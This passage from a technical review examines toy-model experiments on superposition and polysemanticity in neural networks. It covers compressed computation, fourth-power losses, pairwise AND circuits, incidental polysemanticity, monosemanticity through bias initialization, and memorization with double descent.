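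The change complicates efforts to recover a network's features. Shi and colleagues note that a method that looks for a separate direction for each property will count merged directions as failures, even where merging was the best code available. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which mix correlated features in synthetic data when they are limited to using too few features at a time.

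### What the experimenters still supply

Real text removes one objection to the 2022 design, which is that researchers chose the statistics of the data. The text itself determines how often "December" occurs with "Christmas", how unequal the word frequencies are, and how quickly the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fall off. If these statistics had been useless for compression, the clusters and the "Beatles" effect would not have appeared.

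The experimenters did choose the size of the blocks. Prieto and colleagues report that with larger blocks, more words are active in each block, fewer principal components are needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear readout can imitate the network's reconstructions more closely. The balance between constructive interference and filtering therefore depends on a setting with no obvious counterpart in a language model, so the evidence that both mechanisms exist is stronger than the evidence for their proportions.

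The researchers also still stipulate that the features are words. They defend this choice by pointing out that sparse autoencoders trained on language models often find features for words like "sun", "code" and "January". But the input has no coordinate for sport, French text or the time of year, all of which a language model might represent. Constructive interference can therefore be interpreted in two ways. The same weights can be described as using "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas", or as storing a winter-holiday feature that both words activate and reading both words from it. In the first description, correlated word features overlap, while the second has fewer, more abstract features that may hardly overlap at all. The experiment can't show which description is right because the researchers define the features as words before training starts.

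The linear encoder and the tied weights also remain, and Prieto and colleagues list untied autoencoders as future work. Tying the weights is harmless in the exact low-rank case, because the best linear readout already equals the transpose of the encoder, but it may not be harmless in the nonlinear cases. In *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, Khodak (2018) found that word embeddings allow more efficient recovery of bag-of-words vectors than random matrices do. That result used sparse recovery methods instead of a tied ReLU layer, which gives some reassurance that learned codes can exploit co-occurrence without this particular readout.

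The reconstruction loss is the assumption these experiments test least. The small transformer uses a different form of loss, but its task is still to output which words have appeared. A language model, by contrast, can discard a word that no longer helps predict the next one, and it has to combine the words it keeps into something new.

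## Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons

The networks discussed so far only had to reproduce their inputs. A layer of a language model also computes new features from old ones, and each of its neurons applies a nonlinear function to a single number. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse features than the layer has neurons. A network that can store overlapping features may still be unable to do this. Most of the evidence on whether training produces this ability comes from one small network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons.

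### From copying to absolute values

Elhage and colleagues began by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their copying model, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and kept the data and the task. This gave the hidden layer real neurons, but copying non-negative features requires no nonlinear step in the middle. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear. Without biases, a network with enough features could imitate a bias, because many features each added a little to a neuron and their sum was nearly constant. Elhage and colleagues considered this a flaw in the design, since the network used the hidden ReLU only if "absolutely forced". They limited their examples to ten features and five neurons partly to avoid this problem.

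They then changed the task to computing absolute values, with nonzero inputs between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They used separate matrices for the encoder and the readout, and kept the final ReLU. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used one neuron for each feature's positive side and another for its negative side. The main experiment had 100 features, 40 neurons and importances that fell off as 0.8ⁱ. On dense data, each neuron responded to one feature. On sparse data, many neurons responded to several, although those for the most important features tended to respond to only one.

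Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value because computing it requires ReLUs, so the finding that the hidden ReLUs do useful work is built into the task. The task doesn't determine whether features share neurons, and the plotted weights show that they do. How much the network gains by sharing is harder to measure. Elhage and colleagues note that losses at different sparsities aren't comparable, since making the data sparser changes the task. One could instead fix the sparsity and compare the network with one that gives 20 features two neurons each and drops the other 80. But with these importance weights, the first 20 features carry 98.8% of the total importance, so even perfect sharing could gain very little.

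Part of the mechanism has been worked out in one network. A shared neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½ and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Each feature then reaches its own output at the right strength, but the first also leaks into the second output at four times its strength, and the second leaks into the first output at a quarter of its strength. Another neuron cancels the large leak by pushing the second output below zero, and the final ReLU turns the negative value into zero. So this network, like the copying model, relies on a final ReLU to remove negative interference.

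### Compressed computation

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network without a final ReLU as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They called the task compressed computation. Each of the 100 inputs is nonzero with probability p = 0.01, and nonzero values are uniform between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E gives every input its own unit-length direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes the resulting vector as input, while a residual connection, a standard part of language models, carries the vector past the layer unchanged to be added to the layer's output. The transpose of W_E then maps the sum to 100 outputs.

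The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), and the loss is plain squared error. The residual connection supplies xᵢ, so the layer must compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

The naive solution gives 50 features a neuron each and drops the rest. A dropped feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, because the half of its values that are negative produce no error. Averaged over all 100 features and divided by p, the loss is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss and treated all 100 inputs about equally. For an input of 1, it gave an output of roughly 1.6, where the target was 2.

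Braun and colleagues were careful not to conclude that the network was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They suspected that the solutions depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they chose a separate name. They also explain that they used 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width. Since they chose the setup partly for this advantage, it is important to know how the width produced it.

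### A second task hidden in the labels

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random embedding. (Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both papers, as well as the later study that changed the loss, so much of this dispute is a research group correcting its own work.) Written out, the output of the original network is

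W_Eᵀ(W_E x + W′_out ReLU(W′_in W_E x)) = W_EᵀW_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in x)

where W_in and W_out absorb the embedding. If the 100 random directions were exactly perpendicular, W_EᵀW_E would be the identity, and the residual connection would deliver x perfectly. They aren't, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. Call the discrepancy M = Id − W_EᵀW_E. Its diagonal is zero, and its other entries have a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Setting the output equal to the target x + ReLU(x) and rearranging gives

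W_out ReLU(W_in x) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The layer therefore has to compute the ReLUs and cancel the leakage. Bhagat and colleagues found that cancelling the leakage accounts for the whole advantage over the naive loss on sparse inputs, although one would expect it to make the task harder.

They replaced the original architecture with a single layer trained directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M freely. With M = 0, the trained network didn't beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. A random M restored the advantage, and a random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly. When they varied the typical size σ of M's entries from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell as σ grew to about 0.03 and then rose again.

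The loss of a network trained with mixing went straight back to the naive level when training continued on clean labels. This is evidence against the possibility that mixing only helped gradient descent find a good solution that would also work without mixing.

The weights also followed M, with the neurons' read and write directions lying mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights from M alone, without training, by factoring it into two matrices, one of them non-negative. These weights beat the naive loss over a range of σ, but by less than the trained weights did, and they were less sparse.

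The authors say they haven't fully reverse-engineered the network, and they don't report repeating the runs with different random seeds. Their naive baseline of 0.0833 assumes clean labels, and they didn't work out what the best dedicated-neuron solution would achieve with mixing.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

A short calculation explains most of these results and makes the missing seeds less worrying. Suppose exactly one feature, xᵢ, is active. (Bhagat and colleagues found that this extreme case behaves much like p = 0.01.) If xᵢ is positive, each neuron's activation is xᵢ times the positive part of its input weight for that feature. The layer then acts as a linear map G = W_out·ReLU(W_in), where the ReLU applies to the weights. G is a 100 × 100 matrix, but its rank is at most 50 because the layer has only 50 neurons.

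On clean labels, G should equal the identity. The n − m bound from the linear copying network implies that the squared distance between them is at least 100 − 50 = 50. The naive solution achieves exactly 50, which corresponds to the loss of 0.0833. So with one feature active, no setting of the weights can beat the naive solution under squared error, and the failure at M = 0 is an entailed finding in this limit.

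With mixing, G should equal Id + M instead. If M is symmetric, each of its eigenvectors is a combination of inputs that M scales by some factor λ, and Id + M scales it by 1 + λ. A map of rank 50 can keep 50 of these combinations, and each one it drops adds (1 + λ)² to the error. Each dropped combination adds 1 when M is zero, but when M is random, about half of the λ are negative, and the layer can drop exactly those combinations, adding less than 1 for each. It should therefore keep the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, which is where Bhagat and colleagues found the neurons' directions.

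Mixing also has a cost. When an input is negative, its ReLU is zero but the label still contains Mx. The trained encoder weights are mostly non-negative, so a negative input activates few neurons and most of this part of the label goes unmatched. Using the standard formula for the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix, the total comes to approximately

50 − 849σ + 15,000σ²

This is lowest at σ ≈ 0.028, where it equals 38, or a loss of 0.063 on the same scale as 0.0833. This is an estimate, not a strict bound, because it ignores the constraint that activations can't be negative and any use the network makes of negative inputs. Even so, the estimated optimum is close to the one Bhagat and colleagues observed. The original model's embedding width of 1,000 gave it a mixing scale of 0.032, so Braun and colleagues had picked a nearly ideal amount of leakage by picking a width at which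 the network did well.

The equal treatment of all 100 inputs is also less impressive than it looks. At M = 0, a rank-50 projection that treats every feature alike returns each one at half strength. Mixing at σ = 0.03 raises that fraction to about 0.63, close to the 0.6 that Braun's network added to an input of 1.

On dense inputs, where p is above roughly 0.2, the trained networks beat the naive loss for a different reason. They compute the function for half of the features and add a constant to the outputs for the others. They produce this constant by averaging over many active features, and it acts as an imitation bias, as in the 2022 copying model. When Bhagat and colleagues wrote such a solution by hand, it closely matched or outperformed the trained networks.

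However, the rank argument also weakens one of the paper's inferences. Bhagat and colleagues reason that a network computing in superposition should still beat the naive loss when M = 0. With one feature active, no network of this size can beat that loss. A shared code can at best match it, as in the linear copying networks with a free readout. It can do so with non-negative encoder weights and the encoder's pseudoinverse (the linear map that best undoes it) as the readout. So the test shows that the measured advantage came from the mixing, as they say. It doesn't show that 50 neurons can't handle 100 features, or that gradient descent can't find such a solution, because that solution would have no lower squared error than the naive one.

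### Training with a fourth-power loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection. The network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases and 100 outputs. The target is exactly ReLU(x), so there is no mixing to exploit, and each input is active with probability 0.02. With squared error, the trained network still used the naive solution. When they averaged the fourth power of each error instead, it handled all 100 features about equally well.

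The measure of evenness was the standard deviation of the errors across features, divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half all have the same nonzero error. The squared-error network had a ratio of 0.999. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, which differed by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

The solution is simple. The encoder weights fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and the other near −0.02. The large weights determine which neurons respond to each feature, and that set of neurons is the feature's codeword. Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords share only about half a neuron on average. When one feature is active and positive, the neurons in its codeword switch on and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The readout then recovers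 the feature from the active neurons. The readout matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, with a cosine similarity of 0.996.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by moving the activations that one feature produced on its codeword to another feature's codeword, then checking which output was largest. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the largest output was the second feature's. The test was fairly easy to pass because the large weights vary by only about a sixth of their average, so the moved activations closely resembled the ones they replaced.

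Their replacement tests were more demanding. They rebuilt the encoder with one value for all the large weights and another for all the small ones, and used a scaled pseudoinverse as the readout. Only three numbers remained, apart from the list of codewords. They also replaced the learned codewords with designed ones.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
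| Readout tied to a scaled pseudoinverse throughout training | 1.05 |
| Best designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Pseudoinverse readout swapped in after training | 1.15 |
| Designed codewords without reduced overlaps | 1.67 to 1.90 |
| 50 features exact, constant offset on the rest | about 26 |
| 50 features exact, the rest dropped | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

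The best designed code gives every feature five neurons, uses every neuron equally often, and keeps the overlaps between codewords small. It does marginally better than the learned codewords when both have only three free parameters. So which neurons are assigned to which features seems to matter little, as expected when the features are interchangeable.

A gap of about 12% remains unexplained. Neurons that appear in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variance in the large weights. But the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron appears in the same number of codewords, so balancing the load across neurons can't be the whole explanation.

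Restoring the random embedding changed almost nothing. A version with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding also had evenly spread errors, with a ratio of 0.06. With the original 100 features and a 50-dimensional embedding, the errors were less even, with a ratio of 0.20. These two tests checked only the spread of the errors, not the mechanism, and the paper describes their results as indications.

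### Whether the exponent assumes the answer

The exponent largely decides whether the network drops features. Compare one error of size 1 with 100 errors of size 0.1. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. With one feature active, the rank argument sets a minimum total squared error, and both dropping and sharing can reach it. An exponent above 2 favors the solution that spreads its errors over many outputs. This explains why 2.5 worked as well as 8. It also suggests that an exponent below 2 would favor dropping features, but the sweep didn't test exponents that low.

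The same reasoning predicts how strongly the network should respond to each feature. Suppose that every feature comes out at a fraction g of its true value. Because the rank is at most 50, the squared false outputs on the other 99 features must add up to at least g² on average, for an active feature of value 1. If they are spread evenly, the fourth-power loss is proportional to

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

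which is lowest at g ≈ 0.82. The trained network has a measured slope of 0.81. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the undershoot as a response to interference, since shrinking the correct output also shrinks the false ones. The calculation gives the amount without training anything.

By squared error, this network is worse than the naive one. With one positive feature of value 1 active, its total squared error is at least (1 − 0.81)² + 0.81², or about 0.69. The naive solution averages 0.5, since it makes no error on half of the features and an error of 1 on the others. The paper's comparison of errors by feature can suggest the opposite, because it measures each feature's own output only when that feature is positive, which leaves out false outputs for other features. The losses in the table do include these false outputs, which is important because a loss that counted only the active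 feature would make the problem trivial. But a ratio of 28 in fourth powers corresponds to a ratio of only about 2.3 in the size of the errors.

The choice of loss nearly stipulates the finding that no feature is dropped. The loss uses the fourth power because it penalizes outliers, and a dropped feature is an outlier by construction. The stated intuition was that this loss should favor approximating all features about equally over computing some perfectly and ignoring the rest.

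Other parts of the result were not built into the loss. Spreading errors evenly doesn't require sparse codewords, since a dense code can do it too. Among the designed codes, five neurons per feature worked best, so the short codewords probably reflect what works well for this task and architecture. Training reached nearly the same length, though nothing specified it. Gradient descent also found a good solution consistently across seeds, which the loss couldn't guarantee.

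It is therefore reasonable to say that the new loss reveals a capacity, in the sense that the 50 neurons could always implement this code, whatever the loss. A person can even write the code down by hand. The experiment shows that training finds it when the loss favors it. Whether training a real network favors such a code depends on what the later layers do with errors. If they apply thresholds, 100 tiny errors may be harmless while one missing feature is a serious problem, so the fourth power is the better approximation. If they add up many features linearly, small errors can accumulate, and squared error may be the better choice. The toy network has no later layers, so the experiment can't show which case applies to real networks.

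Shi and colleagues reach a similar judgment. They accept the interventions as support for the proposed mechanism within the tested model, but they don't think the comparison establishes a general difference between the training pressure needed to store features and that needed to compute with them. The copying results support their caution, because linear copying networks had also failed to show clear superposition under squared error but had shown it under a fourth-power loss. Both settings use a linear readout.

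The fourth-power network may still be doing little computation. When a single positive feature is active, the task is the same as storing the feature in 50 dimensions and reading it back. The nonlinear part is outputting zero for negative inputs, which each neuron's own ReLU does almost automatically if its large weights are positive. ReLU is thus about the easiest function to compute with shared ReLU neurons, and functions that combine two features are a harder test.

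### Learning every pairwise AND

A natural task of this kind is to compute the AND of every pair of binary features, which is on only when both features are on. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that one layer can approximate all the pairwise ANDs of m sparse features with a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3), even if the input features are in superposition. Their construction connects each neuron to a small random subset of the features, much like the codewords in the fourth-power network. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logic, computing k outputs takes at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons.

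These theorems establish what a layer can do. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to see what they learn. The inputs are 100 binary features, exactly three of which are on in each example. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons feeds a linear readout with one output for each pair of features. The inputs and outputs are not in superposition, so any sharing must occur in the neurons.

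Here too the experimenter adjusted the loss. With three features on, only 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both members on, while 291 have one and 4,656 have none. A network that always output zero would be correct on 99.94% of the pairs. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three kinds of pair contribute equally, which makes each error on a true AND count about 1,550 times as much as an error on a pair with both features off. He justifies this by treating the readout as a proxy for later layers that need many of these ANDs. Like the fourth power, the weighting penalizes the network for ignoring rare cases, so the network attempts all the ANDs largely because the loss was chosen to make it do so.

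The networks learned to connect every neuron to every input, rather than learning the sparse construction. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any pair of features, the two weights sort the neurons into four classes. If we ignore the other inputs and take a bias of 0.05, the activations are as follows.

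| Features on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 on the first, −0.25 on the second | −0.25 on the first, 0.1 on the second | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the two in the middle, and multiplying by 4 gives 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last, which is the AND. The third active feature adds noise to every neuron, but the readout reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of neurons. Other combinations of the same four classes give other logical functions, such as whether exactly one of the two features is on.

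Newgas estimates that with s active features and d neurons, the variance of this dense circuit's output scales as s²/d. For the sparse construction he gets s/(√d·log²m), which is larger when s is small enough compared with √d/log²m. Using more neurons for each AND makes each neuron noisier but lets the readout average over more of them. He notes that the argument rests on approximations he hasn't proved. Weight decay also favors the dense circuit, because it penalizes a few large weights more than many small ones. When ten or more features were active, the networks tended towards cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4 times the number of active features in the pair.

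The network trained to compute ReLUs learned the sparse codewords that Hänni and colleagues had proposed for ANDs, whereas the network trained to compute ANDs learned a dense code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call their match with the theory suggestive, not exact, because the theory concerns a different task. Sparse binary codes also appeared in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a 2026 forum post by Gibson, where the network has to report which inputs are active, whatever their size. (A Bloom filter records which items are in a set by switching on several shared bits for each item.) That post doesn't fully explain its trained network either. The type of code seems to depend on the function, the loss and the regularization, so neither the ReLU experiment nor the AND experiment is a reliable guide to the codes inside a language model.

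Newgas's most informative variation removed the shortage of neurons. It used 4,950 neurons, enough for a perfect solution in which each AND has its own neuron, but the network still learned the dense circuit. In the copying models, features overlapped because there were too few dimensions for each to have its own. Here the features shared neurons without any such shortage, presumably because of the averaging and the weight decay. Finding that a trained layer spreads each computation over many neurons is therefore weak evidence that the layer has more functions to compute than neurons.

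Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, which learned a similar pattern of weights. Learning the two-valued weights lowered the loss by only a constant factor. He accepts that one could read his result as showing that a linear readout can recover any logical function of sparse binary features, with some error, if those features lie in sufficiently random directions. On that reading, most of the network's ability to compute ANDs was present at initialization.

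## What initialization and finite data contribute

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In Newgas's widest network, features shared neurons because averaging over many neurons reduced noise. Features can also share a neuron by chance, because of the random initial weights. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second origin of polysemantic neurons, alongside having too few neurons for the features.

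### Two features on one neuron by chance

The forum report *Incidental polysemanticity* works through the mechanism in a variant of the 2022 model. It keeps the tied weights and the final ReLU but has no biases, and it has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). Each training example switches on exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations:

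L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

Here ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights. Unlike in the basic 2022 model, individual neurons matter, because the penalty for representing a feature is lowest when it is stored on a single neuron, with a weight close to 1 or −1.

Each feature can have a neuron to itself, but two features can also share one as an antipodal pair, with weights of opposite sign. Since the two are never on together, the pair causes no errors. Both arrangements have the same loss, so the number of shared neurons depends on training, which goes as follows:

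1. At the start, every feature has small random weights on all m neurons.
2. The reconstruction error pushes each weight away from zero in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes it back with constant strength λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow, and the others shrink.
3. As the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights. The number left falls roughly as 1/(λt)² with training time t, until only one remains.
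4. The surviving weight is usually the one that started out largest. If two features started with their largest weights on the same neuron and with opposite signs, nothing separates them. If the signs are the same, interference shrinks both weights, and at least one feature has to settle on another neuron.

With n features and m neurons, any two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features therefore have n(n − 1)/(2m) expected collisions. Half of these have opposite signs, which leaves about n(n − 1)/(4m) shared neurons. With 10 features and 20 neurons, there are 45 pairs, 2.25 expected collisions and about 1.1 shared neurons. So even a layer with twice as many neurons as it needs will typically have a polysemantic one.

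In the experiments, networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons followed this formula fairly closely, which gives about 64 shared neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. The agreement at 256 neurons is a little surprising, because three or more features often start on the same neuron there, and the features that lose a collision must settle elsewhere. But if every neuron has a positive and a negative side, and each feature ends up on a random side that no other feature occupies, the expected number of neurons with both sides occupied is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2), which is almost the same as the formula's value.

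A reader of the forum report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If features were independent, as in the 2022 data, the reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, and perhaps none if features were active often enough. The researchers agreed someone should test this, but thought unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

Co-occurrence would increase the loss when two features share a neuron, but training wouldn't necessarily separate them. Suppose training gives one of the features a small weight b on an unused neuron. The reconstruction error doesn't depend on the sign of b, so it can only fall in proportion to b², whereas the penalty rises in proportion to |b|. For small b, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the shared arrangement is a local minimum however often the features occur together. Co-occurrence could only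 separate the features earlier in training, while both still have weights on many neurons.

The L1 penalty is a larger limitation. *Incidental polysemanticity* concedes that such penalties are uncommon and are not the main reason individual neurons matter in modern networks. The later workshop paper reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect, so the mechanism doesn't depend on this penalty. The opposite-sign pairs also need hidden neurons that can go negative, which ReLU neurons can't. The forum report leaves nonlinear hidden layers to future work. It suggests that neurons might also share features harmlessly if the features belong to different contexts that the network can tell apart.

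### Why polysemantic neurons don't reveal their cause

In the 2022 network with ten features and five neurons, the neurons became more polysemantic as the features became sparser. At densities of 0.04 or below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons (five neurons form ten pairs). This is what the capacity story predicts. But polysemantic neurons in a real network don't confirm that story, because chance collisions and rotated features produce them too.

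The two explanations predict different results in wider layers. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, polysemanticity could disappear once there were as many neurons as features. The expected number of chance collisions, however, falls only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. With 10,000 features, the formula gives about 2,500 shared neurons in a layer of 10,000, 250 in a layer of 100,000, and one in a layer of 25 million. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to remove incidental polysemanticity. The forum report proposes a more efficient method, which is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy, and continue training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

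Looking at directions as well as neurons doesn't settle the matter either, because the two features on a shared neuron have overlapping directions and a ReLU readout recovers both. They therefore meet the definition of superposition even though the layer has dimensions to spare. Shi and colleagues note that the stronger claim, that a layer holds more features than dimensions, requires showing that the number of recoverable features exceeds the width. Labeling neurons doesn't establish how many features are recoverable.

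### Changing training to make neurons monosemantic

If initialization influences which features share neurons, a researcher should be able to reduce the sharing by initializing differently. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did this with a network that must recover 512 sparse features from a random compression into 64 dimensions. It has one layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, followed by a linear readout. The compression imposes the overlap in the input, so the experiment examines how the recovery of features is distributed across neurons. Each feature has density 1/64, so eight are active on average. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they switched on the features one at a time.

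Networks trained at different learning rates reached indistinguishable losses, but their neurons were very different. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these are separate minima, because otherwise the networks would have kept drifting from one kind of solution to the other after the loss leveled off.

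The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which stop them from responding to weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore lowered all the initial biases by 1. With this change alone, no neuron would have fired, so the gradient would have vanished and training would have stalled. To prevent this, they added a slight weight decay to the biases only, which moved the biases back towards zero until the neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with losses similar to before.

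An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, although the same penalty keeps features on shared neurons in the collision experiment. In both cases the penalty favors solutions in which few neurons respond to each feature. The results differ because two features in the collision experiment can share a linear neuron by using opposite signs, which isn't possible with the ReLU neurons here.

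In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, the initial bias had to be below roughly −√p, or about −0.13 at the usual density. The average number of active features had to be below the 64 input dimensions, and at about twice that number almost no neurons were monosemantic. Very rare features needed slower bias decay and longer training, because otherwise the biases had mostly decayed before the network learned the features. The method also worked with unequal feature frequencies and with GeLU neurons, although the GeLU networks needed an initial bias close to −1. When the task was to compute absolute values, a negative bias worked only with a high learning rate or slow decay.

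Networks with 256, 384 or 512 neurons had slightly higher losses when they started with negative biases, while those with more than 512 had slightly lower losses. The higher losses are hard to square with the paper's claim that the method doesn't increase the loss even when features outnumber neurons. Wider layers also need more computation, and making the connections sparse to reduce it raised the loss so much that dense networks did better with the same amount of computation.

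Some polysemantic neurons always remained: 33 for 32 input dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Together they formed a nearly linear map that raised each output slightly, in proportion to its input. The rank of such a map can't exceed the number of input dimensions, so more neurons would have added nothing to it. This part of the polysemanticity seems to come from the task rather than the initialization.

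The capacity explanation still holds in a weaker form. The number of neurons affects which arrangement has the lower loss, and the researchers tend to see polysemanticity as a response to having too few neurons. But when there are enough neurons, the starting biases and the learning rate determine whether the network reaches the monosemantic arrangement.

### Training on a fixed set of examples

The 2022 networks were trained on new synthetic examples at every step. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on fixed datasets of T examples. They used 10,000 equally important features with density 0.001 and, in the main experiments, two hidden dimensions. They rescaled every example to length 1 to make memorization easier. They trained each network for 50,000 steps, using the whole dataset at each step, with a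 weight decay of 0.01.

On small datasets, the feature directions (the columns of W) were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the *training examples* formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network arranged the examples as the 2022 networks arranged features. Henighan and colleagues applied the formula for feature dimensionality to the examples' hidden vectors, h = Wx, and found that each example had a dimensionality of about 2/T, as expected for such a polygon.

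The sparsity of the data explains why this works. An example has about ten active features, and two examples have on average only 0.01 active features in common. The examples are therefore nearly perpendicular to one another, and no two ever appear at once, so to the network they are like T sparse features that never occur together. If the examples are exactly perpendicular, suitable weights for a polygon of any size can be written down directly. The output also contains a scaled copy of each neighboring example, and a negative bias has to remove it. For this to leave the right example at full strength, the squared length of the hidden vectors must be

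1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

which is about 1.4 for 5 examples and 46 for 30. This is why Henighan and colleagues say that memorizing any number of examples would take unlimited numerical precision. The lengths in their networks peaked at around 30 examples.

On large datasets, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995, much as it would with unlimited data. At intermediate sizes, from about 700 to 5,000 examples in the original runs, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean shape. Jermyn replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but his middle range ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference.

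Jermyn also found that changing the density shifted when the network started to store features, but changing the weight decay did not. Across different densities, networks started to store features once each feature had appeared in roughly ten examples, though this pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions.

The transition coincides with double descent, in which the loss on new examples first gets worse and then better as the dataset or the network grows. Henighan and colleagues trained on four random datasets of each size, and the average test loss had a bump in the middle range. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, because every example has length 1, and storing five of the 10,000 features perfectly lowers this by only about 0.0005. The bump reached about 1.01, so the networks in the middle range did slightly worse than one that always outputs zero. The bump reached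 5,000 in Jermyn's replication, so its existence is much better established than its height.

The bump also appeared at other hidden sizes, and for some dataset sizes a larger network did worse than a smaller one. With four hidden dimensions, more training made the bump larger, but raising the weight decay to 1 removed it. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at Tübingen, found double descent with fewer and less sparse features, other losses, and a ReLU between the layers. These replications matter because the original result took careful tuning, and the researchers kept the best of several runs for some experiments.

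Repeated examples can displace features even in a large dataset. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of the five features. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and none of the features.

Chris Olah looked for the same effect in a small handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. A few training images had almost 100 times the typical dimensionality, and these tended to look odd. He was tempted to conclude that the classifier had memorized them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

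A network trained on a small dataset has thousands of overlapping feature directions in W, but it can't recover those features from new examples. It therefore doesn't meet the part of the definition of superposition that requires recovery, though someone who inspected only W might take it for extreme superposition.

### How much each cause explains in trained networks

In the collision and bias experiments, the loss permits several arrangements, and the initial weights or the learning rate determine which one the network reaches. In the finite-data experiment, the loss is different, because an average over 30 examples has a different minimum from an average over the whole distribution. The number of shared neurons and the switch from examples to features both depend on training. But one can derive the expected number of collisions without training, and also the polygon's weights once the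 examples are fixed.

The forum report asked whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and the 2024 paper called for research into how much of it is avoidable. Work since 2025 has narrowed the question but not answered it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to each class of text in a dataset. For the two classes of IMDB film reviews, these sets overlap by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random sets. The paper calls this polysemanticity "irrespective of its cause". The figure may overstate the mixing of unrelated features, since positive and negative reviews share most of their subject matter.

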